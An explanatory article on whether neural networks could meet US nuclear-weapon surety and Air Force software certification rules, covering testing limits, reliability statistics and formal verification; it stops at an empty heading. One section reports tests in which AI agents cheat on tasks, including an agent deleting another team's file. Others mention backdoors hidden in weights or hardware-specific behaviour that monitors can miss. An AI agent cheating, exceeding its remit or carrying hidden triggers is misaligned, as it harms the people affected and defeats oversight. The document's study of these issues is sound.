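# Can machine learning be certified to the "always/never" standard for nuclear weapons?

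## What "always/never" requires, and how a trained network measures against it

The United States requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises its use, and never detonate at any other time or for any other reason. This rule is usually called "always/never". *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook on the stockpile, uses it to sum up what officials call nuclear surety, which means keeping the weapons safe, secure and under positive control.

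The Department of Energy designs and builds the warheads. The Department of Defense has custody of them for most of their lives and runs the aircraft, missiles and launch controls around them. The wider system of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) covers NC3 modernisation and the place of artificial intelligence in it. Whether a machine-learning component could meet the always/never rule anywhere in these systems depends on certification, an authority's formal decision that an item meets its written criteria.

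Machine learning here mostly means neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The first layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Engineers write a layer as *y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the input, *W* and *b* hold the weights and *f* is the simple function. Each layer's output feeds the next, and the last layer gives an answer, perhaps a score for how likely it is that the image shows a missile launch. Programmers can write all this in a few dozen lines of code, but the weights come from training. A program runs the network on thousands or millions of examples, measures how far its answers are from the right ones and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce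 the error. How well the network performs depends on these weights, none of which a person chose. When training ends, developers can freeze the weights, and the network becomes a fixed calculation stored in a file.

### The standards and the numbers

The Department of Defense has four surety standards. In the wording that the Department of the Air Force (2023) prints in its general design manual, DAFMAN 91-118, there must be "positive measures" (design features, safety rules, procedures or other controls) to:

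1. prevent weapons that are in accidents, or that an aircraft has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield;
2. prevent deliberate prearming, arming, launching or releasing, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
3. prevent inadvertent prearming, arming, launching or releasing in all normal and credible abnormal environments;
4. ensure adequate security.

All four standards belong to the "never" half of the rule, and none requires that a weapon work. Officials updated them in December 2024. Until then, they had not changed in substance since 1960, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. The department's instruction containing the update also extends the surety programme to cover cybersecurity, supply-chain risk and threats from emerging technology. The Air Force manuals still use the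 earlier wording.

The standards contain no probabilities. Those come from separate design criteria for the weapons. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) restated these criteria in August 2026 with the long-standing figures unchanged. In normal environments, meaning expected storage, transport and operational conditions, the chance of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an abnormal environment, such as a plane crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. The last criterion, one-point safety, covers a weapon whose high explosive goes off at a single point, as it might if a bullet struck it. The chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must then not exceed one in a million.

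So "never" means, on paper, a very small probability. The Department of Energy acknowledges in the same order that the word "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee.

The first two criteria apply only before the weapon receives its enabling inputs, the special signals that operate its safety devices. This condition matters a great deal for software, because a warhead can meet the one-in-a-billion figure and still detonate wrongly if something upstream sends those signals at the wrong time. All three criteria govern weapons, so they don't set failure rates for software or limit false alarms in a warning centre.

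The Department of the Air Force has its own figures for the delivery systems in between. They cover faults and failures in the weapon system that set off a critical function, meaning one that readies a nuclear weapon for use. One of them, the limit on an inadvertent programmed launch, is stricter than anything in the warhead criteria:

| Fault or failure | Probability must be below |
|---|---|
| Inadvertent programmed launch of a ground-launched missile | 1 in 10¹² per missile lifetime |
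| Accidental ignition of a missile's propulsion | 1 in 10⁷ per missile lifetime |
| Inadvertent sending of the prearm signals | 1 in 10⁶ per delivery vehicle lifetime |
| Wrongly issued signal that navigation is valid | 1 in 10³ per missile |

All certified equipment that interfaces with a critical function must demonstrate compliance with these limits, so a learned component inside it would be subject to them too. The published figures do not cover launch codes or nuclear command and control. The Air Force tells designers to ask its safety staff for the numerical standards that protect launch codes against unauthorised use. A Department of Defense manual refers to a separate directive for the safety and security of nuclear command and control, S-5210.81, whose prefix marks it as secret.

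### How warheads meet them

Nobody could test a warhead a billion times, so designers rely on physics and on an arrangement simple enough to reason about.

The parts a weapon needs to detonate sit inside an exclusion region, a physical barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy such as lightning. Because the weapon must still work when ordered, the barrier has a gateway called the stronglink, a switch that behaves like a combination lock. It opens only for one complex pattern of long and short pulses, and any other pattern locks it in the safe position. Engineers analyse the patterns to make sure nothing in nature resembles them, and the Department of Defense puts the chance of a natural source opening a stronglink at far less than one in a million.

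Modern weapons have two stronglinks with different patterns. One represents human intent. The weapon is not allowed to store its pattern, so a person has to enter it. The other responds to the weapon's trajectory, such as a ballistic missile's warhead leaving and re-entering the atmosphere. If the two are independent, their failure probabilities multiply. For example, two hypothetical barriers that each fail once in 100,000 cases would fail together once in ten billion. A shared flaw would invalidate this calculation, so independence is itself a design principle.

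A fierce enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier. Weapons therefore also contain weaklinks, parts that are essential for detonation and that fail at lower levels of heat or shock than the stronglinks beside them. By the time the barrier fails, the weapon can no longer detonate.

None of this requires the electronics to make a good decision in the middle of an accident. As the Department of Defense explains it, safety concerns how things fail, reliability concerns what must work, and weapon safety relies mostly on passive features. The Department of Energy's ranking of safety measures has the same preference. Designers should remove the hazard if they can, otherwise use engineered features, passive ones ahead of active ones, and rely on procedures last. A neural network is a demanding active measure because any safety it provides depends on its computing the right answer. Its certifier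 could not use the warhead's safety argument and would have to use the rules for software.

### How the Air Force certifies nuclear software

An aircraft or missile must be certified before it may carry a nuclear weapon. According to the DoD Inspector General (2024), the Air Force Nuclear Certification Program determines whether equipment, software, people, procedures and organisations meet the surety standards and can perform their nuclear missions. The main text for software is DAFMAN 91-119, the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), last amended in August 2022. It regulates how software is designed, coded and checked, but gives no failure probability for it.

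Its central idea is the Critical Signal, an action or message that helps ready a weapon for use or make it safe. Critical Signals include authorising, prearming, arming, launching and releasing. They also include navigation validation, which checks that a guided weapon is headed for its authorised target, and the Safing Command, which returns a weapon to a safe state. Critical Signals must originate in human intent, meaning the action of an authorised person. The Air Force warns against, for example, a system that prearms a weapon automatically unless the operator throws a switch. Before issuing the final, irreversible signal to launch or release, software must receive two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident.

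How strictly the Air Force checks software depends on how close the software comes to these signals. The lightest check, Nuclear Safety Regression Testing, is for updates to certified systems that don't change the nuclear code, and the developer may run it. The next level, the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation, is for components such as those that pass targeting data or supply navigation information. An organisation outside the developer's company must do this evaluation, and its staff may not join the development team for at least three years after they leave. The organisation rebuilds the software from source and compares the result with the delivered version bit for bit.

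Software that initiates, alters or validates a Critical Signal gets the strictest level of review, the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. The cross-check team does everything the middle level requires and also looks for unintended functions and deliberate sabotage, using procedures it writes itself and keeps from the developer. The Air Force then certifies the release as a whole. It will not certify individual components of nuclear critical software, so a programme cannot buy a pre-approved neural network and plug it in.

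Under DAFMAN 91-119, if an operator turns the launch keys and the software fails to pass the signal on, that is a reliability problem but generally not a safety concern, because nothing has happened without authorisation. If the software has already passed on a prearm signal and fails to cancel it when the operator withdraws consent, that is a safety problem. The manual does cover reliability in returning the system to a safe state. A certificate under it is therefore mostly evidence for "never". For a neural network, this means that the same mistake, failing to send a required signal, could be tolerable in one position and disqualifying in another.

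### A frozen network, clause by clause

The manual contains no mention of machine learning or artificial intelligence. What follows is an interpretation of its clauses, with no official standing.

Suppose a guided missile carries a small neural network, with frozen weights, that compares camera images of the ground with stored maps and decides whether to issue the navigation validation signal. That is a Critical Signal, so the network would face cross-check analysis. The numerical limit for this function is one wrong signal per thousand missiles, which is mild by nuclear standards, but the software rules would be harder to meet.

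Several of these requirements are manageable for machine learning, although they look frightening. Software may not modify its own instructions (8.4), and a frozen network does not. A network that kept learning in service would be a problem, because the Air Force allows only certified configurations into operational use (8.3.3). The ban on random execution (8.16.2) applies only to software that cancels Critical Signals or issues Safing Commands, and a network like this one draws no random numbers after training anyway. Chatbots do, but only because their developers choose to have them pick words partly by chance.

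The language rule (9.2) recommends only Ada, C and C++ for new software and rejects just-in-time compilation, in which the computer translates the program as it runs. Much common machine-learning software would fail this rule, but the finished network is multiplication and addition, which an engineer can write in plain C with a fixed layout in memory. Size is a harder limit because components that affect Critical Signals may not run on general-purpose computers (9.6.2). That rules out a large language model on ordinary servers, however well it behaves.

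The Air Force defines software to include external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect what a weapon system does (2.1.1.1). That definition covers a network's weights as well as its C code, so a program office can't exempt the weights by calling them data. Four clauses are awkward to apply to weights.

The first concerns readability. Source code, including machine-generated code, should be "intelligible and easily audited" by the verifying organisation (4.4.3.1). An auditor could read the C code in an afternoon and learn almost nothing about when the network will approve a location, because that information is in the weights, which are a long list of decimals. The program office could reasonably reply that the training program and training images are the source, and the weights are the compiled product. The verifiers would then have to repeat the training and obtain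 an identical file, which is feasible for a small network if they control the hardware, the software versions and every random choice. But an auditor who understands the training script knows how the weights were produced and still cannot tell from it what the network will do over a snow-covered valley. The clause uses "should" rather than "shall", which leaves some room for judgement.

The mandatory rule on requirements (8.2.1.1) says developers must have a process that makes safety requirements complete, correct and verifiable, and that traces them down to the lowest unit of software, "typically the function or procedure". On a generous reading, the lowest unit is the whole network, and the requirement "approve only correct locations" traces to it, but that trace is of no use to a reviewer. In ordinary software, tracing lets a reviewer point to a line and name the requirement it serves,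 or notice that it serves none. Nobody can do that for an individual weight in a network. Completeness is a bigger problem. People use machine learning for this kind of task because they cannot fully write down what makes one patch of ground match another in every season and angle of light, so the requirement is hard to call complete.

The network does better on the single-purpose requirement (8.2.8), under which the lowest-level components directly responsible for a Critical Signal must have no other function. A terrain matcher could plausibly pass because it performs only one task. A general-purpose language model could not plausibly pass, since it can perform many unrelated tasks.

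The central clause of cross-check analysis (4.6.4) requires the team to verify that the system performs only authorised functions, only when it receives authorisation, "and nothing else". Reviewers can follow each branch of conventional code and ask what triggers it, but the network has no branches of that sort. Testing every input is also impractical, because a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades of grey has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, a number with nearly ten thousand digits. Exhaustive testing works only when there are far fewer possibilities. A team could test all 65,536 possible inputs to a tiny network that read two 8-bit numbers, and the Air Force accepts one otherwise forbidden memory technique if the developer tests every possible combination of addresses (8.8.2). Sabotage is also relevant to this clause, since someone could plant a hidden behaviour in the weights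 during training.

Two of the manual's more routine safeguards are also much less effective for neural networks. The Air Force's preferred way to show that software contains no unused code is to confirm that tests have run every statement (8.15.1.3). In a neural network, processing a single image runs nearly every statement, so the network passes at once and reviewers learn very little. Software must also detect and respond to faults that affect Critical Signals (8.10.5). But a network can mistake one valley for another even when its arithmetic is correct and its memory is intact, so the software may not detect a fault.

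Repairs to a network are also harder to verify. When verifiers find a defect in ordinary code, the developer changes a few lines and can show which parts the change affects. The usual repair for a network is more training, which can change every weight. Changes must go through the same complete testing process as original code (8.2.1.8), and the developer of a retrained network would be unable to show that any part was unaffected.

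### Deviations and the unfinished rewrite

None of these clauses is absolute. A program office that cannot comply with a requirement may seek a deviation (2.7), and the Air Force will accept a final configuration for certification if it meets every requirement except those with approved deviations (8.3.1). In principle, a neural network could therefore be used in a nuclear weapon system with deviations from the traceability requirement and even from "nothing else". The applicant would presumably have to offer other evidence that gives the same confidence. An Air Force deviation would not remove the four surety standards, because they come from the Department of Defense.

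The rules may also change. Defense Mirror reported in *DoD Inspector General's Office Evaluates U.S.A.F.'s Nuclear Design Certification for Aircraft* that the inspector general's review of how the Air Force had certified three aircraft to carry the B61-12 bomb led to a recommendation to update DAFMAN 91-119 with clearer guidance on independent verification. A caption in the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) places a rewriting conference at Kirtland Air Force Base in June 2025. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists worked on the text for three days, aiming to keep up with emerging technology and give acquisition programmes more flexibility. The Safety Center expected to publish the new manual later that year, but the Air Force's publications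 site still carried the 2022 text in July 2026. Segura's account does not mention machine learning.

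## What testing and process audits can show

An applicant who wanted a deviation for a neural network would probably start with test results, and a short calculation shows the limit of what they can prove. Suppose a component has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is 5%, a test with no failures gives 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below *p*. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

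| Failure probability ruled out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7/*p*.

Most of the Air Force's limits apply to a whole lifetime, so they are stricter than they look. For instance, the chance of inadvertently sending the prearm signals must stay below one in a million per delivery vehicle lifetime. A component that made one relevant decision a second for 30 years would make nearly a billion decisions, so the chance of failure on each would have to stay below about one in 10¹⁵. Testers would need to observe roughly three quadrillion decisions without a failure, which would take 90 years at a million decisions a second.

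### The argument from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 used this arithmetic to make a general case against certifying critical software by testing it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA listed "nuclear-warhead arming" among the uses that worried them. Their main example was a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. If it failed at exactly that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

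Debugging does not make the required testing time practical. Engineers can plot how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs and extrapolate the curve. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The curve implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

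Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of 1.14 million years. They set this case aside because flight controls read their inputs ten or more times a second, but it is more relevant to nuclear weapons. The terrain-matching network from the previous section might run once per missile flight, so testers could simulate thousands of flights in an afternoon. A warning network that processes sensor data day and night is much harder to test. To show with 95% confidence that it raises a false alarm less than once in ten years on average, testers would need 30 years of representative data without a false alarm. They could replay recordings at high speed, but someone would still have to collect the 30 years of data.

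The other paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), took a Bayesian approach, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the software and updates it as evidence arrives. It showed that an assessor with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for *t*₀ hours without failure should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. A more confident prior raises that chance, but to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the software will probably run for a million hours without failure, the assessor must more or less believe it before testing.

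Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether the belief could come from the developer's record. If a method has produced *n* good products out of *n*, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that the next product is good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that probability is 11/12, so the new product has a one in twelve chance of falling short.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and judged that their basic message still held, although cheap computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. They also thought that because developers who follow a strict process are trying to remove every fault, their work is evidence that the software has no faults. It is little help in determining whether the failure rate is one in a million or one in ten million, which is the kind of claim assessors usually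 use it to support.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed experiments to test a theory of certification based on the probability that a program is fault-free. If an assessor is 90% sure that it is, the chance that it survives any number of future uses is at least 90%, because fault-free software never fails. A record of operation without failures then adds confidence about the remaining 10%. This is the best answer to the 1993 argument for conventional code, but it does not transfer well to neural networks. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) starts from the premise that an AI system "will always retain shortcomings", and few engineers would claim that an image classifier never makes a mistake. An assessor who puts the chance of perfection near zero must again rely on counting trials without failures.

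More recent Bayesian work tries to prevent assessors from choosing a convenient prior. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the worst-case probability of future failure-free operation across a collection of possible priors. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may resemble one another and the other evidence is weak, a cautious assessor can become less confident as failure-free tests accumulate. One possible explanation is that a mediocre system can also pass a long series of tests if testers keep giving it nearly the same problem.

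### Why the bound is optimistic for a network

The 3/*p* rule assumes that testers draw inputs from the operational profile, the range and frequency of inputs that the system will meet in real use. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. At the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but neither used the mix of animals that the classifier would meet in Germany.

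Nobody knows the right mix of test inputs for a network meant to recognise a nuclear attack, because no data exist on a real nuclear attack on the United States. Developers can use test launches, space launches and simulations, but a network may do well on simulated attacks because of some regularity in the simulator. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy for a mismatch between test and use. Testers can reweight each result by how much more often that kind of input occurs in use than in the test. The guarantee holds only if they know this ratio and it has an upper limit. A developer who deliberately over-samples night-time images knows the ratio, but developers would have to guess it for a nuclear attack.

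The paper's main result also shows how much testing is needed when a system can fail in many different ways. Its method bounds the chance that the next session reveals a kind of failure that testers haven't seen before. In a trial on about 5,000 real sessions of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories, getting the bound below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. The zero-failure rule would need only about 30 failure-free trials for a 10% bound, but it can't be used once a failure appears, and failures were common in these sessions.

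The 3/*p* rule assumes that inputs are drawn at random, but an adversary makes matters worse by searching for inputs that fool the sensor. If a network failed on one in a trillion of all possible 64-by-64-pixel images, the number of images that fooled it would still have more than 9,800 digits. Most would look like static, and an enemy could not physically produce most of them, but it would need only one that it could use in practice.

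It is also easy to overstate how independent the trials are. A thousand frames from one flight over one valley are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Retraining the network then resets the count of trials to zero. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that even in ordinary software, a bad repair can do unlimited harm to reliability, and they saw no way to rule this out except another long period of running without failure. With a retrained network, testers can't argue that most of the old evidence still applies. They would also need new test cases, because a network retrained to pass the old ones can no longer be fairly tested on them.

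Computing time is the smallest of these problems. A graphics processor that ran a small network 10,000 times a second would finish three billion trials in under four days. But someone has to supply three billion realistic inputs and know the right answer to each. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that once tests are easy to run, doubts about the test equipment and how the answers are judged start to dominate. If the answer key is wrong once in 100,000 cases, no number of trials will establish a failure rate of one in a billion.

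### What current AI tests measure

Published tests of leading AI models don't supply an operational failure rate either. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, one test measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaging each model's rate over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest average cheating rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

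These figures are useful for comparing models, but 0.8% is an average over 25 situations that Gray Swan's researchers wrote. Those situations don't occur equally often in real work, and a list with more file deletions would produce a different average. Repeating a scenario five times shows how consistently an agent behaves in it but doesn't test new situations.

Scoring can also introduce errors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cheating by AI models, using another language model to read the record of each run. Because this monitor can miss cases, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents its results as lower bounds. To certify a "never" requirement, a certifier needs an upper bound on failures.

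### How civil aviation handles the limit

Airliners have flown with critical software for decades, though no one has demonstrated its failure rate by testing. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, but Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that this limit excluded software faults. For software, the industry relies on a separate document, now called DO-178C, which sets no numerical limit on errors. According to an earlier edition, the available methods of estimating such numbers could not be trusted enough. DO-178C keeps this position on software reliability models, which, in the words quoted by *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

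DO-178C requires evidence about the development process instead. Developers write down requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and have other people review the work. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the program that their tests have exercised. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. Littlewood and Strigini criticized this approach for requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove the software achieves it, accepting some other, insufficient method. In 2011 they added that hardly anyone had collected evidence on how well the recommended practices work.

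A neural network passes aviation's coverage test as easily as it passes the Air Force's check for unused code. A simple network's code may contain only one decision, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a single image will usually exercise both outcomes. A network with random weights would get the same perfect score, because its code is identical.

Researchers have proposed better measures, based on what happens inside the network, such as the share of its neurons (the individual units in each layer) that the tests have activated. But in a network with 300 neurons, a few well-chosen images might switch every neuron on and off at least once while covering only a few of the up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible on-off combinations. Wiesbrock reviewed several such measures, including one modelled on aviation's strictest coverage rule, and concluded that they can point to systematic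 errors but don't prove that the network does its job.

### Attempts to write new rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper replaces some of this evidence with evidence about data. Developers define the conditions in which a network will operate, then show that the training and test data cover those conditions and represent them fairly. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones or networks that keep learning in service. Drafts of a joint industry standard, SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, are narrower, covering only supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) that ends before the system enters service. The terrain matcher could fit within both, but neither approach supplies examples of events that have never happened.

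The US military has gone less far in public. The Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), an airworthiness advisory, says that learning algorithms typically don't meet all of its verification criteria for safety-critical software. Program offices may therefore need special architectures and a tailored set of standards. The advisory urges them to consult the Air Force's specialists early but doesn't say what the tailored standards should contain. It also describes neural networks as non-deterministic, although a network can be deterministic if it is frozen after training.

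Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US warheads, has worked on the question more directly. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) described a five-year goal of moving towards a certification process for trusted AI. The plan adapts a scheme that Sandia already uses to grade computer simulations, which at its highest level requires independent review and a full account of every uncertainty. The scheme only partly fits machine learning, because checking a simulation includes checking that it solves its equations correctly, and a neural network doesn't start from equations. Acquesta also listed features of Sandia's work that make machine learning difficult to use, including sparse data, possible adversaries and problems that require extrapolation beyond the available data. The worked example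 was a model of an epidemic, which is very different from a component inside a weapon.

Darling, Milewicz and colleagues at Sandia called current certification models "ill-equipped" to handle machine learning in a 2024 poster, *Toward Certifying Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They considered current ways of assessing a model's credibility necessary but insufficient. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for warheads, had already recommended limits on AI in its 2023 strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, by Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues. The strategy says that until researchers resolve these problems, high-consequence decisions should use AI only for validated solutions or with a person in the loop.

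More paperwork would not necessarily help. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) warns that safety assessment can drift into producing documents that nobody properly understands, and that automation may speed this up.

### Where testing could be enough

Testing can support more modest targets. For example, 30,000 representative trials without a failure would support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. British nuclear regulators assumed in their early-1990s guidance that safety-critical software would never do better than that. Littlewood and Strigini had shown only how much evidence each reliability claim needs, and they complained in 2011 that readers credited them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses.

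Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, show how an assessor might get such a number for a classifier. Their method estimates the probability of misclassifying a random input by combining the operational profile with evidence of how often small changes to an input cause a wrong answer. The team, which included researchers from Britain's defence laboratory, tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They argue that every practical application has some acceptable level of risk, so an assessor needs to show only that the failure probability is below the required threshold, not that it is zero, which would be unrealistic.

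The terrain matcher is a good candidate for this argument. Its limit is one wrong validation per thousand missiles, so 3,000 simulated flights without a wrong validation would be enough, and pictures of the ground are plentiful. The developer could run a new set of flights after every retraining. The flights would have to include off-course missiles, bad weather and snow in realistic proportions, and allow for smoke, bomb damage and camouflage, which peacetime pictures mostly lack.

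Factory inspection looks easier still, because the inputs come from the real production line and a human inspector can check the results. Ahrens and colleagues suggest using AI to screen weapon parts for defects, but they also note that the weapons complex often makes small quantities of unique parts. If the AI judged all 50 parts in a run correctly, that would rule out only error rates above about 6%.

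## What proof and inspection of a network can show

A test covers only the inputs that testers tried. Formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program or network satisfies a precisely stated property, can cover every input in a region at once, including inputs that nobody would think to test. An engineer chooses the region and a property that the output must have for every input in it. A program called a solver then searches the region for an input whose output breaks the property. If the solver finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the property holds throughout the region. The solver may also run out of time before it can show whether the property holds.

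### How a solver works

Suppose a toy network has one input, *x*, and two neurons. One neuron computes *x* and the other computes −*x*, both replace negative results with zero, and the network outputs their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. The solver first calculates bounds for the whole range at once. Each neuron's value must lie between 0 and 1, so the output can't exceed 2, which is true but too weak to prove the property. The solver then splits the range into two cases. If *x* is zero or more, the second neuron gives zero and the output is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first neuron gives zero and the output is again at most 1. The two cases cover the whole range, so two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 0.9, the solver would have returned a counterexample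 such as *x* = 1.

In a larger network every neuron can require a split, so 300 neurons could in theory produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Solvers are useful in practice because good bounds make many of these splits unnecessary.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that fit in 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

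The team checked ten properties. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. The solver took about eight hours in total to prove this for all 42 networks tested. Another property took 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. For one network, the solver found an input on which the advice was inconsistent with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain the network to fix this. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out errors between the tested points.

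### Scale

Solvers have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of those problems had originally taken days.

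| Problem set | Weights per network | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner did worst in this table on vision transformers, even though they are a tiny fraction of the size of VGG-16. Vision transformers use the same kind of architecture as language models. The size of the input region matters too, and most of these regions are very small. The transformer problems let each colour value change by at most one step out of 255. The moving-camera problems cover shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre, a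 distance a missile's camera would travel in well under a microsecond.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks still fall far short of nuclear requirements. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained this way, classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66% of the test images, it was correct and a solver could also prove that changing pixel values by up to two steps out of 255 would not alter the answer. The classifier may still be right about an image without such a proof, but the certifier then has only test results for that image.

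Solvers can be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from one of the stronger tools and one from the winner. They eventually want solvers to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would suit a cross-check team that must work independently of the developer.

The competition's new specification format can also describe more than one network, so a developer could use it to try to prove that a retrained terrain matcher gives the same answers as the old one throughout a region. That would make repairs to a network easier to verify.

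Proofs about language models remain mostly out of reach. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every possible text. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces, so there are about 10⁴⁷ texts only ten pieces long. Solvers that use the model's internals can do better, but only for inputs close to a given text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certifying GPT-2's next word piece in 40% of 50 samples, for very small changes to the numbers that represent the text. A smaller safety margin raised this to 54% but allowed some false certificates.

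### Exact numbers and running code

Most solvers treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results, so the output can depend on the order and precision of the operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that a verifier can be correct about a network's mathematical formula but wrong about the network as it actually runs. It also showed that an attacker who knows enough about the hardware and software can hide behaviour that appears only when the network runs on them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested for such errors. For three ordinary image classifiers, the false guarantees that turned up involved differences between images far too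 small to be of practical interest. Murray also tested a digit classifier whose weights an adversary had altered. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and a verifier that assumed exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, though at least 24 of those certificates were false.

This limit looks manageable for a nuclear component. Murray's own certifier allows for rounding, rejects every certificate that the search had refuted and takes milliseconds per image. The program implements a machine-checked theory, but the implementation itself is unverified. Because the Air Force certifies a fixed configuration, a developer could fix the processor and the order of operations and have the solver analyse exactly those. Szász and colleagues mention an alternative, fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps the rounding error within known bounds.

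### What the proof would have to define

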